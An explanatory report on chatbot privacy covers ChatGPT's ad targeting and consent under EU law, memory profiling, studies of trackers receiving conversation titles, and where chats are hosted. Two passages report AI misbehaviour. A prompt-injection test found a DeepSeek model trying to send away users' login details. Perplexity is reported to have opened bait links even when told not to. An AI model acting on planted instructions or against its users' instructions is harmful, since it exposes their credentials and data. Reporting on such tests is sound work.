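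The choice of legal basis also makes the rule on sensitive topics more important in Europe. Under Article 9, legitimate interests can't justify using health data, so OpenAI would find it hard to defend an ad chosen on the basis of a conversation about an illness. A court in Cologne has already applied Article 9 to a chatbot. It barred Snap, the company behind Snapchat, from using My AI conversations to target ads, with penalties of up to €250,000 per breach, according to Rijo's *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats* (2026). The court also prohibited pre-ticked boxes for consent to ads. The ruling doesn't bind OpenAI, but it is a useful precedent for anyone who wants to challenge chatbot ads in Germany.

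The main legal question about personalised ads is whether users are free to refuse them. Meta argued for years that it could target ads without asking. Regulators fined it €390 million in January 2023 for treating such ads as part of its contract with users. Later that year they ruled out legitimate interests as a legal basis, which left Meta with consent. Digiday notes that OpenAI is relying on consent from the start.

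Consent can still be doubtful if refusing is expensive. PPC Land cites research that found consent rates of at least 99% on European sites where users had to pay to refuse. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in 2024 that most such schemes fail the GDPR's test of free consent. It recommended offering a free alternative without behavioural advertising.

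Clara Westbrook, a data privacy lawyer at Arbor Law, told Digiday that users of the cheaper plans might feel pressured to upgrade if they don't want OpenAI to use their data for ads of any kind. This is a fair worry, but OpenAI's scheme looks better than most. Users on the Free plan can refuse personalisation and see generic ads without losing any of the plan, or they can remove ads entirely by accepting fewer messages. The arrangement is oddest for people on Go, who already pay but can't trade messages for an ad-free service. To get rid of ads, they have to move down to Free or up to Plus.

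### Why reports disagreed about past chats

News coverage in 2026 could easily have confused Europeans about whether ChatGPT's ads draw on old conversations. Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* reported in June that OpenAI would show ads in the EU only to people who had opted in. The August policy introduced generic ads for people who hadn't, and included past chats in the data used for personalised ads. Yet Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reported that earlier chats were not used, "at least not yet".

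The August accounts are compatible, because the policy sets out what OpenAI may do once it has asked for consent, and it hadn't asked yet. On 15 August, OpenAI emailed European users to say that ads would not be personalised at first, and that it would ask each user to choose before personalised ads began, according to PPC Land, which quotes the email. Ads started on 24 August without personalisation.

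The October help page still described personalised ads as "not initially available" in the EEA and Switzerland, and OpenAI's advertising guidance, as it appeared online on 19 November, also treated them as unavailable there. So if the woman in Lyon saw a mattress ad that autumn, it should have been chosen using only her current chat, her location, the time and her device. The exclusion doesn't mention Britain, where ads began in June, but OpenAI's European policy also requires consent for personalised ads there.

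Memory complicates this a little. ChatGPT might answer the question about mattresses by saying that a firm one could help with her headaches, which she mentioned in January but not in this conversation. The headaches are then part of the current chat. The help page lists "personalized model responses" among the signals only for users who have personalised ads switched on. OpenAI therefore seems to keep such replies from influencing generic ads, but it doesn't explain how.

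In the United States, by contrast, ads have drawn on past chats by default since the first day of the test, and OpenAI tells users that they can turn personalisation off. A second switch, labelled "Past chats and memory", lets people exclude old conversations but keep ads based on their ad history. Neither switch stops ads based on the current chat. Because most people never change a default, far more Americans than Europeans are likely to see ads that draw on their past chats, even though the two systems offer similar choices.

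### What advertisers receive and what they supply

OpenAI gives advertisers totals, such as the number of views and clicks. It says advertisers never receive a user's chats, memories, name, email address, precise location or IP address. If a user messages a company through its ad, the company sees only those messages.

An advertiser can still infer something about a user's conversation from a click. Suppose a furniture shop runs an ad with the context hint "people setting up a new home after a separation" and links it to a web page it uses only for that ad. Anyone who arrives on that page has probably been talking to ChatGPT about a separation. If they then buy a bed, the shop also has their name and address. The shop would sometimes be wrong, because OpenAI treats hints as guidance. But OpenAI's promise about what it tells advertisers doesn't cover what they learn from their own websites.

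Advertisers can also give data to OpenAI. They can report what people bought, partly through trackers on their own sites, so that OpenAI can work out which ads lead to sales. They can also upload lists of people.

The reporter who revealed Project Lily tested this system by buying two ads, as *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes. Both ads told users that "ChatGPT isn't private" and linked to the earlier article. 404 Media aimed them at people asking about privacy or current technology. The test showed that someone with no special status could place an ad next to conversations on a chosen subject. It also showed that advertisers can choose their audience by uploading email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI checks to see which belong to ChatGPT users.

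OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, the guidance for advertisers, gives the rules in more detail. An advertiser can use a list in three ways:

- to show a campaign only to the people on the list, if at least 25,000 of them match ChatGPT users
- to bid up to ten times more, or as little as a tenth, for people on the list, with the same minimum
- to keep a campaign away from people on the list, with no minimum

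Cox describes the threshold as a list of more than 25,000 entries, but the rule is stricter, because entries that match nobody don't count. Under the guidance, OpenAI also requires at least 25,000 people to remain after exclusions, so an advertiser can't include a list of 25,000 people and then exclude all but one. Advertisers can't see who matched, and OpenAI usually deletes the uploaded file within 24 hours.

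These limits make it difficult to single out one person, but they do little for somebody who objects to being on the list. A customer who gave a shop an email address three years ago probably didn't expect the shop to pass it to OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) reports that Zach Edwards, co-founder of the advertising research company DecryptAds, told 404 Media that advertisers who share such data should have to register as data brokers and give people a way to remove it.

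Advertisers can upload the data in hashed form. A hash is a string of characters computed from an email address or phone number, and recovering the original from the string is very hard. But the same address always produces the same string, so OpenAI can hash its own users' addresses and look for matches, which is the purpose of the upload. Hashing protects the list if a stranger steals it, but a company that already has a person's address can still identify them.

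As Cox acknowledges, customer lists are fairly standard in online advertising. ChatGPT can combine them with a live conversation, which is newer. A bank could ask OpenAI to show an ad only to its existing customers and include a hint about people who are thinking of changing banks.

OpenAI advises advertisers to avoid customer lists in the EEA and Switzerland while personalisation is unavailable there. This suggests it regards matching users to a list as a form of personalisation, so it presumably also stops matching Americans who turn personalisation off. But OpenAI doesn't confirm this on its October help page, where it promises only to stop using other chats, ad history and ad topics.

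### The data OpenAI shares to advertise itself

OpenAI also advertises on other companies' sites and shares user data to target those ads. According to an undated OpenAI help page, the company gives social networks and large advertising platforms a cookie ID (a code that identifies a browser), an IP address, or a hashed email address or phone number. It can also include basic facts, such as whether the person has signed up for the free plan. The platform can then find that person and show them an ad for a paid subscription. OpenAI doesn't share conversations or uploaded files for this purpose.

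OpenAI's advertising of itself is separate from the ads it shows inside ChatGPT. This is why it can promise that advertisers in ChatGPT never receive an IP address, even though it sends IP addresses to the platforms where it advertises itself.

The Keyword reports that OpenAI disclosed the practice in its US policy on 30 April 2026, and that marketing cookies were on by default for free users but not for Plus subscribers. Users can opt out under Settings > Data controls > Marketing privacy. OpenAI acknowledges that some state laws class the practice as "targeted advertising" or as sharing data for advertising across sites.

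This sharing probably does little harm to most people. A social network learns that someone uses ChatGPT, as more than a billion others do, but not what they ask it.

### Meta AI, Copilot, Gemini and Claude

*Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) explains that Meta uses conversations with Meta AI to target ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta announced the practice in October 2025 and began it that December. In Meta's example, a user who chats about hiking later sees ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive subjects for ads, and it initially excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea.

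Users will find it harder to notice that a chat has influenced an ad on Meta's apps than in ChatGPT. A mattress ad directly below a ChatGPT answer about mattresses has an obvious cause, but one on Instagram three days later could come from a conversation with Meta AI, a visit to a shop's website or a friend's interests, and the user has little chance of working out which. Meta can also combine chats with years of social media activity, whereas OpenAI has had to build its advertising records almost from nothing. Incognito Chat should be an exception, because Meta can't read those messages and so can't use them to target ads.

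Microsoft's Copilot showed ads in the chat as of 6 December 2026, according to Zoltan. The Gemini app and Claude showed none. However, Google already puts ads in the AI answers on its search page. It was also recruiting someone to work on ads for Gemini, less than a year after the head of Google DeepMind said there were no plans for them. Anthropic has publicly mocked chatbot ads, so introducing them would be embarrassing for the company, but it is technically possible.

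### How memory builds a profile

A chatbot without ads can still hold a profile of its user. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their health, finances, interests or behaviour. Companies can do this for advertising, but also to tailor a chatbot's replies to the user's circumstances, which often makes the replies more useful.

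According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, files in the user's Library and connected apps such as Gmail. A profile builds up from details that seem unimportant by themselves. Suppose the woman in Lyon describes her headaches in January, in February asks for help with a letter to her landlord about late rent, and in March asks for ideas for her daughter's sixth birthday. Anyone who reads all three conversations knows that she is a tenant with money problems, a young child and a possible illness, though she never set out to tell ChatGPT this.

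An email account contains at least as much about most people as their chatbot conversations do, but anyone looking for personal details has to search thousands of messages, many of them receipts and newsletters. A chatbot's memory system selects those details and puts them in a short summary. This saves users from repeating themselves, and it would also save time for anyone else who obtained the summary, such as an investigator, a hacker or a jealous partner with access to the phone. The contractors in Project Lily saw such a summary above the prompts they were rating.

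A chatbot's memory can also be wrong about people. If the woman asks about the side effects of her mother-in-law's heart medicine, the chatbot might record in its summary that she takes it herself. The error could then affect the advice she receives about painkillers, which seems a more serious risk than an irrelevant ad.

Connected apps extend the profile to other people, since an inbox may contain a sister's news about her divorce or a colleague's complaints about the boss.

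### What a model can infer

A language model can also infer facts the user never stated. It learns from its training text which words and habits tend to go with which places, ages and jobs. For example, people around Lyon often call a funfair a "vogue", a word that most other French people use only for fashion. Someone who asks what time the vogue closes gives a good clue to where they live, even if they have turned off location access and removed their name.

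Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this kind of guessing in *Beyond Memorization*, a 2023 study. They collected the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked people to label what the comments revealed about each user's age, sex, location, place of birth, income, education, occupation and relationship status. They gave the same comments to several language models. GPT-4, the most accurate, was right about 85% of the time on its first guess and about 95% of the time within three. It was also far cheaper and faster than the human labellers. Software that removes identifiers from text lowered the accuracy but didn't stop the guessing.

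The 85% applies only to traits that a careful reader could work out, because the correct answers came from people who had read the comments. Many users reveal less. On the other hand, people tell a chatbot things that they wouldn't post on Reddit, where they know they are writing in public. GPT-4 is also a very old model by the standards of late 2026.

This adds to the doubts about whether de-identified chats stay anonymous. Guesses at someone's city, age and job can together greatly narrow down who they are, particularly in a small town.

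Personality is harder to infer than location. In the 2024 paper *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Heinrich Peters, Moran Cerf and Sandra Matz had people talk to a chatbot based on GPT-4 and compared its estimates of five broad traits, such as extraversion, with the participants' own questionnaire answers. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to draw out relevant information, the average correlation was 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. It fell to 0.22 when they put more weight on natural conversation.

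These correlations are modest. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that the estimates account for, roughly 20% in the first case and 5% in the second. An employer who chose staff this way would make many mistakes, but an advertiser can profit from much weaker information, because showing one person the wrong ad costs a few cents and a slight improvement over millions of people is worth a lot.

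The difference between the two conditions may matter more than either number. Measured by the correlation, the chatbot learned about twice as much when it steered the conversation, and participants didn't enjoy it any less. Steering users like this for advertising would be a serious abuse, but there is no public evidence that any provider does it.

### What providers are known to do

OpenAI infers at least one trait that users may not have stated, which is whether they are under 18. Its system considers the age a user gives, how long the account has existed, the times of day the person uses it, their habits over time and the general topics they discuss. OpenAI uses the result to withhold ads from teenagers, a purpose few people would object to. But this means OpenAI can already use conversations to make a prediction about a person, and it does so on a very large scale.

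Where ad personalisation is available, OpenAI also keeps a record of each user's interests. According to Search Engine Land, one tab in the ad settings lists the ads a user has seen, and another stores preferences inferred from their reactions to ads. Users can delete both without deleting their chats, and OpenAI removes the data from its servers within 30 days. Advertising companies rarely let people inspect this much, though the preferences tab shows only topics, not why a particular sentence in a past chat led to a particular ad.

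It is not known whether OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft infers people's personality, politics or illnesses from chats to sell ads. OpenAI denies in its US policy that it makes such inferences from sensitive data, and Meta says it excludes sensitive subjects. The experiments show only what the technology can do, so they are not evidence that these companies do it.

The denials are hard to check because a system can use a trait without having a label for it. Suppose that people who write about headaches and poor sleep tend to click on ads for blackout curtains. Software that learns from clicks will start showing them those ads. The ads would then depend on people's illnesses even if nobody at the company had created a category called "migraine sufferers", and the company could sincerely say that it had never inferred anybody's illness.

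Outsiders have begun to collect evidence about the ads in ChatGPT. The site ChatGPT Ad Library sends typical consumer questions to ChatGPT and records the responses. Bot Mutiny reports that the site had captured at least 43,410 different ads by October 2026. These records can show which subjects attract advertisers, but they reveal little about profiling unless the accounts used to ask the questions have realistic histories.

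A better test would use pairs of accounts. Researchers could spend several months discussing headaches on one account and gardening on the other, then ask both the same question about mattresses many times and compare the ads. A consistent difference would show that past chats about health influence advertising. The test should start with American accounts, since OpenAI already allows past chats to affect ads in the United States.

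## What trackers on chatbot websites and apps receive

Some chatbot sites have revealed the topics of users' conversations to advertising and analytics companies through trackers, which are pieces of code that these companies supply to site owners. In the largest of three studies from 2026, half of the 42 chatbot sites examined sent trackers the titles of conversations, and nine sent users' prompts word for word. The studies don't show what the companies did with this data.

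### How a page title gives a conversation away

Most websites carry trackers. HTTP Archive, a project that surveys the web, has found at least one on 75% of pages.

Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, explain what the same code does on a chatbot site. The team, from Stony Brook University in New York, ran its tests in May 2026 for a security conference the following year. Suppose the woman in Lyon signs up for a chatbot whose site carries a tracker:

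1. Her browser loads the page and runs the tracker's code, which stores a cookie containing an ID number.
2. She types her email address into the sign-up form. The code reads the address and sends it, or a hash of it, to the tracker's company.
3. She describes her headaches. The chatbot replies and names the conversation "Headaches for three weeks", and the site makes this the title of the page.
4. She opens another conversation and later comes back to this one. The site treats each conversation as a separate page, so the tracker records a page view and sends the title with her ID number.
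5. The company matches the two ID numbers. It can now tell that the owner of that email address has been asking about headaches.

On a shoe shop's site, the title in step 4 might be "Men's Running Shoes", which the shop wrote in advance and shows to every customer. A chatbot service generates the title from what the user has just typed, so the same tracking code collects a summary of a private conversation. Titles on ordinary sites can be revealing too, for example on a page about divorce, but they show only what somebody read, not what that person said about their own marriage.

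Bekos and colleagues tested nine of the sites one action at a time to see when they sent conversation titles to trackers. Six sent the title or the prompt as soon as the user submitted a message, and all nine did so when the user reopened an older conversation. On Writesonic, a writing tool, deleting a conversation also sent its title to Google Analytics.

Some sites disclosed more than a conversation's title. You.com put the user's prompt into the page's web address, which many trackers record automatically. Other sites used Microsoft Clarity, a "session replay" tool that lets a site's owner watch how people use a page. It works by copying the text on the page, which on a chatbot site is the conversation. On Writesonic and a chatbot called ZenoChat, Clarity copied the prompt from the box where the user typed it, before the conversation had a title.

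Bekos and colleagues think the sites mostly disclose this information by accident, because they installed ordinary tracking tools without considering what a chatbot's page titles contain. This is plausible because the tools read titles by default. But a company that asks people to confide in its product should check what its pages send to trackers.

### The three studies

In *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, tested 20 popular chatbot sites. They opened a new account on each site, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded everything the browser sent. They then searched the recordings for the prompt, the conversation's title, its link or ID, and the user's name and email address, including hashed versions.

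Seventeen of the 20 sites sent information to at least one third party, and 15 sent the link or ID of the conversation. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text from both the prompt and the reply to Clarity. On ChatOn, this included the chatbot's advice about which pharmacies sell home tests. Genspark also sent the full prompt to Google Maps to display a map.

Bekos and colleagues covered more sites and did more on each one. Between 6 and 20 May 2026, they tested 25 general-purpose chatbots and 17 specialised ones for education, health and law. They ran the tests from the eastern United States and accepted all cookies. On the general-purpose sites, they asked about the weather, asked for a dentist in a new chat, and then moved between the two conversations.

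Thirteen of the 25 general-purpose sites sent conversation titles to trackers, and four of these also sent prompts. Eleven of the 13 also sent a tracker the user's email address, but the email address and the title sometimes went to different companies, so not all 11 let a company put a name to a conversation. At eight sites, one company received both. At six of those, the researchers could see how to link the two, because they were in the same message or came with the same ID.

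The specialised sites protected users' data no better. Eight of the 17 sent titles, and those eight also sent the user's email address to at least one outside company. Five of the 17 sent prompts. On a health chatbot, trackers received the full text of a test message about feeling anxious and sleeping badly. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and the email address together to Meta and to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

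The third study, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid. It covers fewer services but includes phone apps and different cookie choices. The team tested the websites of nine chatbots and the Android apps of the eight that have one. Six websites and three apps passed on links, titles, prompts or screenshots of conversations. The team counted 44 outside organisations across the nine services.

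*6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes tests conducted in Spain in May 2026 using questions about a medical condition. *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that five websites sent conversation links to a total of nine trackers. Three sent titles, and the recipients included Meta, TikTok and Google's ad network DoubleClick.

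The table shows what each study found at the best-known services. The last column follows the accounts by Cornelißen and Rijo.

| Service | Jazlan and colleagues | Bekos and colleagues | Oliveira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Conversation ID | Title to Meta, email to Google | Conversation ID to Datadog |
| Gemini | Nothing outside Google | No title or prompt | Google's own Firebase tool in the app |
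| Claude | Name, email and a keyword from the prompt to Intercom | No title or prompt | Conversation ID to Datadog; activity to 11 ad platforms if the user accepts cookies |
| Grok | Conversation ID | Title to Google | Link and title to Meta and TikTok; message text and a screenshot when the user shares a chat |
| DeepSeek | Conversation ID | Title and email to ByteDance | Contact with two companies linked to device identification |
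| Copilot | Conversation link | No title or prompt | Phone's advertising ID to Adjust |
| Meta AI | Nothing outside Meta | No title or prompt | Phone's device ID to Meta |
| Perplexity | Hashed email to Singular | No title or prompt | Hashed email to Singular |

Datadog helps companies find faults in their software, and Intercom runs customer-support windows. Adjust and Singular measure the results of marketing.

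### Why the counts don't match

The three results (17 of 20, 21 of 42 and six of nine) measure different things. Jazlan and colleagues counted a site if it sent a third party any of the information they searched for. Bekos and colleagues looked for complete titles and prompts. Oliveira and colleagues also counted links and screenshots.

This probably explains some of the disagreements in the table. Claude appears in the Californian results because a single word from the prompt, such as "pregnancy", reached Intercom in a page title. The Stony Brook team searched for the whole title and reported nothing for Claude. The team also moved between conversations, which gave trackers more chances to collect a title than a single-prompt test would. Sites also often add and remove trackers, so two correct studies a few weeks apart can differ.

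The teams also define a third party differently. When Gemini sends data to Google Analytics, Jazlan and colleagues treat this as Google sending data to itself, so they report that Gemini, Meta AI and DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai contacted no third parties. Oliveira and colleagues count advertising and analytics services as third parties even if they belong to the company that runs the chatbot, which is partly why they found at least one at every service.

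The Californian definition is closer to everyday language, but the Spanish one is also useful because someone who trusts Google with a chat may not expect its analytics service to receive anything from that chat. Jazlan and colleagues don't seem to apply their own definition consistently. They count 15 sites that sent links or IDs to third parties, but these appear to include Gemini, so the correct figure may be 14.

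None of the studies sorts recipients by their legal role. A company like Datadog would normally be a processor, working for the site's owner. Sending a conversation's ID to Datadog is therefore much less serious than sending its title to Meta, which runs its own advertising business. Reports that ChatGPT and Claude "leak" data to outside companies are hard to judge without knowing which company receives which data.

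The samples are also small. Bekos and colleagues ran one session for each combination of site and account, which the conference's reviewers raised as a concern. Oliveira and colleagues analysed each setup once, after trial runs had given consistent results. One recording can prove that a title went to Meta, but not how many users this happens to.

### Refusing cookies and other defences

Rijo reports that 80.8% of the third-party services were still active after the Spanish team refused non-essential cookies. This figure counts services, so it doesn't show how much data they receive or how sensitive that data is. The team's third parties also include OneTrust, which supplies cookie banners that have to load before a user can refuse cookies.

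Cornelißen reports that trackers at four of the nine services kept collecting data after users refused cookies. At Claude, by contrast, refusing stopped Meta's tracker, Datadog's monitoring and the forwarding of activity to ad platforms. Refusing cookies is therefore worth doing, but users can't tell from a site's banner whether it will work there.

Ad blockers help with trackers that run in the browser, but they can't stop a provider from collecting data itself and forwarding it from its own servers. Both Claude and Grok did this for users who had accepted all cookies. Anthropic forwarded users' activity to 11 advertising platforms, including Facebook, LinkedIn, TikTok, Reddit and Google, but configured the system to leave out conversation titles. Grok forwarded both the conversation's link and its title to Meta and TikTok. This seems less likely to be accidental than a tracker reading titles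 by default, because someone at Grok's provider had to set it up, although that person may not have considered what a title reveals.

Blocking trackers in a browser doesn't stop phone apps from sending data to other companies. Claude's Android app sent the phone's location coordinates and device ID to Sift Science, which detects fraud. This may be a reasonable security measure, but few people would expect it when they ask a chatbot about their health.

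Paying doesn't seem to help much. Oliveira and colleagues found no clear difference in tracking between free and paid accounts.

Temporary chats shared less with trackers. Jazlan and colleagues repeated their test in the private modes of seven services and found that no third party received the prompt, the title, the link or the user's identity. They started recording only after switching to private mode, so a tracker could already have had the user's email address from an earlier visit. They also tested only one prompt per service. The result still gives users another reason to choose a temporary chat, although the companies don't advertise these modes as protection against trackers.

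### What the recipients can do with the data

A link to a ChatGPT or Claude conversation reveals little, because normally only the account's owner can open it. At Grok, anyone with the link could open a conversation unless the user had changed the setting, and the same was true at Perplexity for conversations held without an account. A company whose tracker received one of these open links could read the whole conversation.

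Researchers at IMDEA published their first findings, on four services, in May 2026. In *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner argues that they presented the findings more dramatically than the evidence justified, because only Grok and some versions of Perplexity sent trackers links that could open a conversation. ndurner also notes that the researchers said they had no evidence of trackers reading conversations.

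A company that receives a conversation's title doesn't need to open the link to learn what the conversation was about. The objection about links is still fair, and the headlines did tend to treat all the services alike.

The Spanish team later placed web addresses in Grok chats as bait to see whether anyone would visit them. According to Cornelißen, the researchers recorded 70 visits from 70 IP addresses in 14 countries over the following hours and days. This doesn't prove that an advertising company had read the chats, because the visits could have come from search engines' crawlers or from Grok's own systems. Perplexity repeatedly opened bait links itself, even when prompted not to.

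No study has shown that Meta, Google or TikTok used the title of a chatbot conversation to choose an ad. Outsiders can see the data arrive but not what the companies do with it. They may discard some of it, or store it without using it. But a company could use the data if it wanted to, particularly where it also has an email address or a cookie that it recognises from other sites.

Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta received more than 70% of the requests that the 25 general-purpose chatbots in the Stony Brook study sent to trackers. Google and Meta each received titles or prompts from eight of the sites. Someone who asks one chatbot about headaches and another about rent could therefore reveal both topics to the same advertising company.

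### Replies, lawsuits and regulators

Some companies fixed the problem quickly. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that Bekos and colleagues had seen collecting titles, and the researchers checked that they were gone. TheLawGPT, a small legal chatbot, changed its tracker's settings after the team contacted it. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace passed the findings to their staff, and Genspark and ChatOn confirmed receiving them.

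The Spanish researchers contacted Grok's provider on 17 April 2026 and had received no answer by the time they finished their September manuscript. On 10 September, Grok's links were still public by default. Even if the company removes trackers from the browser, it may still forward data from its servers, which a browser test may miss.

The simplest fix would be to send trackers the same title, such as "Chat", for every conversation page. Users could still see descriptive titles in their own list, provided the site also stopped tools like Clarity from capturing the text on the page. Jazlan and colleagues recommend keeping session replay off conversation pages, or at least masking the text. Companies could still count their visitors and measure how well their ads perform with these changes in place.

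Privacy policies have given users little warning. All 20 policies that Jazlan and colleagues read disclosed some collection or use of data for purposes such as analytics or advertising, but eight named none of the third parties that the researchers had observed. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn named some recipients but not Clarity, which was receiving the text of conversations. Anthropic did better, with a broad list of the companies on its site and the types of data they receive.

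OpenAI has said on an undated help page that it shares no conversations when it advertises itself on other platforms. This seems to conflict with ChatGPT sending a conversation title to Meta in May, since a title summarizes a conversation, but OpenAI may have written the page after removing the tracker. OpenAI added a note about third-party trackers to its privacy policy on 15 August, though the Spanish researchers don't claim that their work prompted this.

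In the United States, an anonymous user filed a proposed class action against Perplexity, Meta and Google at the end of March 2026 (*Doe v. Perplexity AI*). Two more followed against OpenAI in May (*Lim v. OpenAI* and *Couture v. OpenAI*). According to Bekos and colleagues, the complaints allege that trackers on the chatbot sites sent information about users' conversations to other companies. Perplexity stopped sending conversation links to Meta on 3 April, days after the first complaint. The timing suggests a connection, but removing a tracker is not an admission that using it was illegal.

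The measurements support part of the plaintiffs' allegations about ChatGPT because they show the site sending a title to Meta. They can't establish whether this happened to these plaintiffs or whether the users had agreed to it. The Stony Brook researchers accepted all cookies before they started, so a company could argue that a user who did the same had consented.

Such an argument would be harder to make in Europe. The ePrivacy Directive, the EU law behind cookie banners, requires consent before a site places non-essential trackers on someone's device, and the GDPR requires that people know what they are agreeing to. Guillermo Suárez-Tangil, one of the researchers, says in IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) that the policies mention sharing data with "business partners" but never clearly state that this includes conversations. Jorge García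 Herrero, a lawyer who worked on the study, thinks chatbots should warn users about this as prominently as they warn that AI can make mistakes.

The researchers reported their findings to data protection authorities in the EU and Britain on 13 April. Spain's authority, the AEPD, cited the work on 27 May and asked for the European Data Protection Board to discuss it at a plenary meeting in June. The same trackers run in every member state, so without a joint position a company could face different demands in Madrid and Dublin. The September manuscript doesn't include the outcome of the request. Later that month, del Castillo (2026), in *Investigadores españoles demuestran que ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude y otras IA filtran datos*, reported that European privacy authorities were examining the findings.

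## Where conversations are hosted and how they leave the European Union

A chatbot can involve three companies: the one whose name is on the app, the one that made the model and the one that owns the servers. Users normally know only the first. Someone can use a Chinese model without sending anything to China, and an app with a French name can generate its replies on a server in Virginia.

DeepSeek is the clearest example because its models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download them and run them on their own or rented machines. The licence for R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, also lets other companies build it into their products. The same model can therefore run under very different privacy rules.

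### One question to DeepSeek's model

If the woman in Lyon asks DeepSeek's model about her headaches through DeepSeek's own app, her message goes directly to China. DeepSeek said in its February 2026 policy that it collects, processes and stores personal data there. Other companies in its group may also handle the message for storage, security or training. DeepSeek also tells users in the policy not to provide health data, which rules out her question.

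Another company can download a DeepSeek model and run it in its own app, as the search company Perplexity did with R1 in January 2025, using American servers. DeepSeek doesn't receive these conversations, because a downloaded model is a file of numbers with no built-in connection to its maker.

But a company can offer DeepSeek's model without hosting it, by forwarding each message to DeepSeek's service for developers and showing the user the reply. The conversation then reaches DeepSeek even though the app has another brand. DeepSeek's privacy policy doesn't cover people who use such an app, and refers them to the app developer's policy. Both kinds of app could truthfully advertise that they run on DeepSeek, so a user also needs to know where the model runs.

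| Where she asks | Who can read the chat | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | DeepSeek, its group companies and its contractors | The GDPR and Chinese law |
| Another company's app that forwards messages to DeepSeek | That company and DeepSeek | The GDPR, the law of the company's home country, and Chinese law for DeepSeek's copy |
| An American company's app, with the model on US servers | That company and, in principle, its cloud host | The GDPR and US law |
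| An American company's app, with the model on German servers | That company and, in principle, its cloud host | The GDPR, German law and US law |
| A European company's app on a European host's servers | That company and, in principle, its cloud host | The GDPR and national law |
| Her own laptop | Anyone who can get into the laptop | French law if the police seize it; the GDPR exempts purely personal use |

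The GDPR applies to all the apps in the table because it covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It is harder to enforce against a company with no office or assets there.

The model on her laptop probably wouldn't be the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. Most people instead run smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate it, and these usually give worse answers.

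Running a model locally keeps the chat away from DeepSeek, but it doesn't make the model safe to connect to other accounts. In *DeepSeek and the China data question*, Christakis describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek models on its own machines. The testers hid malicious instructions in the material the models were working on. The most robust DeepSeek model tried to send away users' login details in 37% of cases, compared with an average of 4% for two American models. This matters little to somebody who only types questions, but much more to somebody who lets the model read their email.

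### Hosts, resellers, add-ons and browser extensions

A cloud host could in principle access the conversations on its machines, but a large one would lose a lot of business if it broke its contract by using them. The outside firms that review chats or answer support requests are more likely to see readable text because their work requires it. Christakis recommends that providers tell users which vendors receive readable chats and which receive only redacted or derived data.

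Many chat apps in app stores come from resellers, which charge a subscription and send the user's messages to a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so another company handles the chat. The reseller is the provider, and its own policy determines how long it keeps the chat and whether it shows ads. Turning off training in ChatGPT has no effect on such an app. The company that made the model normally handles these messages under its developer terms, which tend to be stricter than its consumer terms, so the reseller's copy is often the greater privacy risk. The reseller may also be a very small, little-known firm.

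If a user connects an add-on to a chatbot, such as a travel service, the model writes a request to that service and selects which details to include. A hotel request might mention that the guest needs a quiet, dark room because of migraines. The travel service then has this information too.

Browser extensions can collect much more. Many ask for permission to read and change the pages a user visits. This lets them see a conversation after the browser has decrypted it. In December 2025 the security company Koi Security found that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension with more than six million users on Chrome, was copying users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other chatbots.

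The collecting code had arrived in an automatic update that July. It captured both prompts and replies, even when the VPN was off. Users could stop it only by disabling or removing the extension. Koi found the same code in seven other extensions from the same publisher, which brought the total to more than eight million users. The publisher's privacy policy disclosed that it collected AI prompts and shared data with an affiliated data broker, but someone who installs a privacy tool is unlikely to expect this.

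Koi counted installations rather than conversations, so the number of chats that reached the broker is unknown. The chatbots' own safeguards would not have helped, because the extension would still have had a copy of the chats even if OpenAI kept every promise it makes about selling data, training and retention. Removing extensions that can read every page but don't need to is probably one of the most useful precautions a chatbot user can take.

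### When a conversation legally leaves the EU

The GDPR restricts "transfers" of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. The simplest route for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects data well enough. The decision for the United States covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework and promised to follow its rules. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

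Standard contractual clauses are the main alternative. Under these clauses, the recipient abroad promises to protect the data, warn the European sender about government demands if the law allows it, and challenge demands that look unlawful. The people the data is about can enforce some of these promises in court. But a contract between two companies can't bind a government, so the sender must also check whether the other country's law would prevent the recipient from keeping its promises. If so, the sender must add protection, such as encryption the recipient can't undo, or stop sending the data.

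These rules apply fairly clearly to ChatGPT. The woman in Lyon deals with OpenAI Ireland, which makes a transfer when it passes her data to the American company. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI uses the standard clauses only for countries without an adequacy decision.

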